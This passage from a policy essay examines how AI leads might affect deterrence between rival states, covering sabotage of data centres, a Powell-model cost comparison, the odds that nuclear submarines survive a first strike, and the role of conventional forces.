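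Sabotage may also become harder. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on servers in several data centres, and Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models. An attacker would have trouble finding and stopping every project of that size. Destroying a data centre would not erase copies of a model stored elsewhere, so it might gain the attacker only a few months.

Katzke and Futerman regard the same vulnerability as a cause of war. They point out that a conventional or cyber attack might seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation and so be more tempting. This fits the simplified Powell model, in which a full-scale war could have a cost above 0.6 and deter everyone, while sabotage with an expected cost of 0.1 would make attacking tempting again. The threat of sabotage is therefore stable only to the extent that both governments are confident they can keep sabotage limited.

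### Nuclear forces and numbers

A government could also base its deterrence on forces that change slowly and treat any lead in AI as a supplement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to favour nuclear systems that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither side would gain by striking first. A missile submarine hidden at sea can survive such an attack whether or not its owner has the best language model.

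Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence will continue to work. Powerful AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He argues that the stakes are too high to assume these things are impossible, though he does not claim that they are possible.

An attacker would need extraordinary reliability. Suppose a country has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives to retaliate is:

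1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

Even if an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, the chance that at least one survived would be about 11 percent, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. This assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others. If one new detection method worked against all of them, the calculation would overstate the chance that any survived.

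A lead of seven months would leave little time to exploit such a method. The attacker would have to build sensors, spread them over a large part of the ocean and test them without being noticed before the rival had similar AI to help it hide. A cyberattack on command systems is more worrying because it needs no new ships and could take only a few months. Governments can reduce that risk by keeping the systems that launch nuclear weapons simple and separate from other networks.

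Few governments would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a hacked power grid, or perhaps even over a blockade, so conventional forces have to deter such acts. Bauschard criticizes the argument for AI dominance for neglecting manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. In Ukraine, drone factories outlasted nearly every design they produced.

AI can still make such forces a good deal stronger. Better models could help a navy repair its ships sooner, or let one operator control more drones, and many of these gains would remain after a rival had obtained the same model. The armed forces would keep updating their software, but they would buy enough ships, missiles and drones to fight an enemy with equally good AI. A rival would then still see an attack as a bad idea even if the next model arrived five months late.
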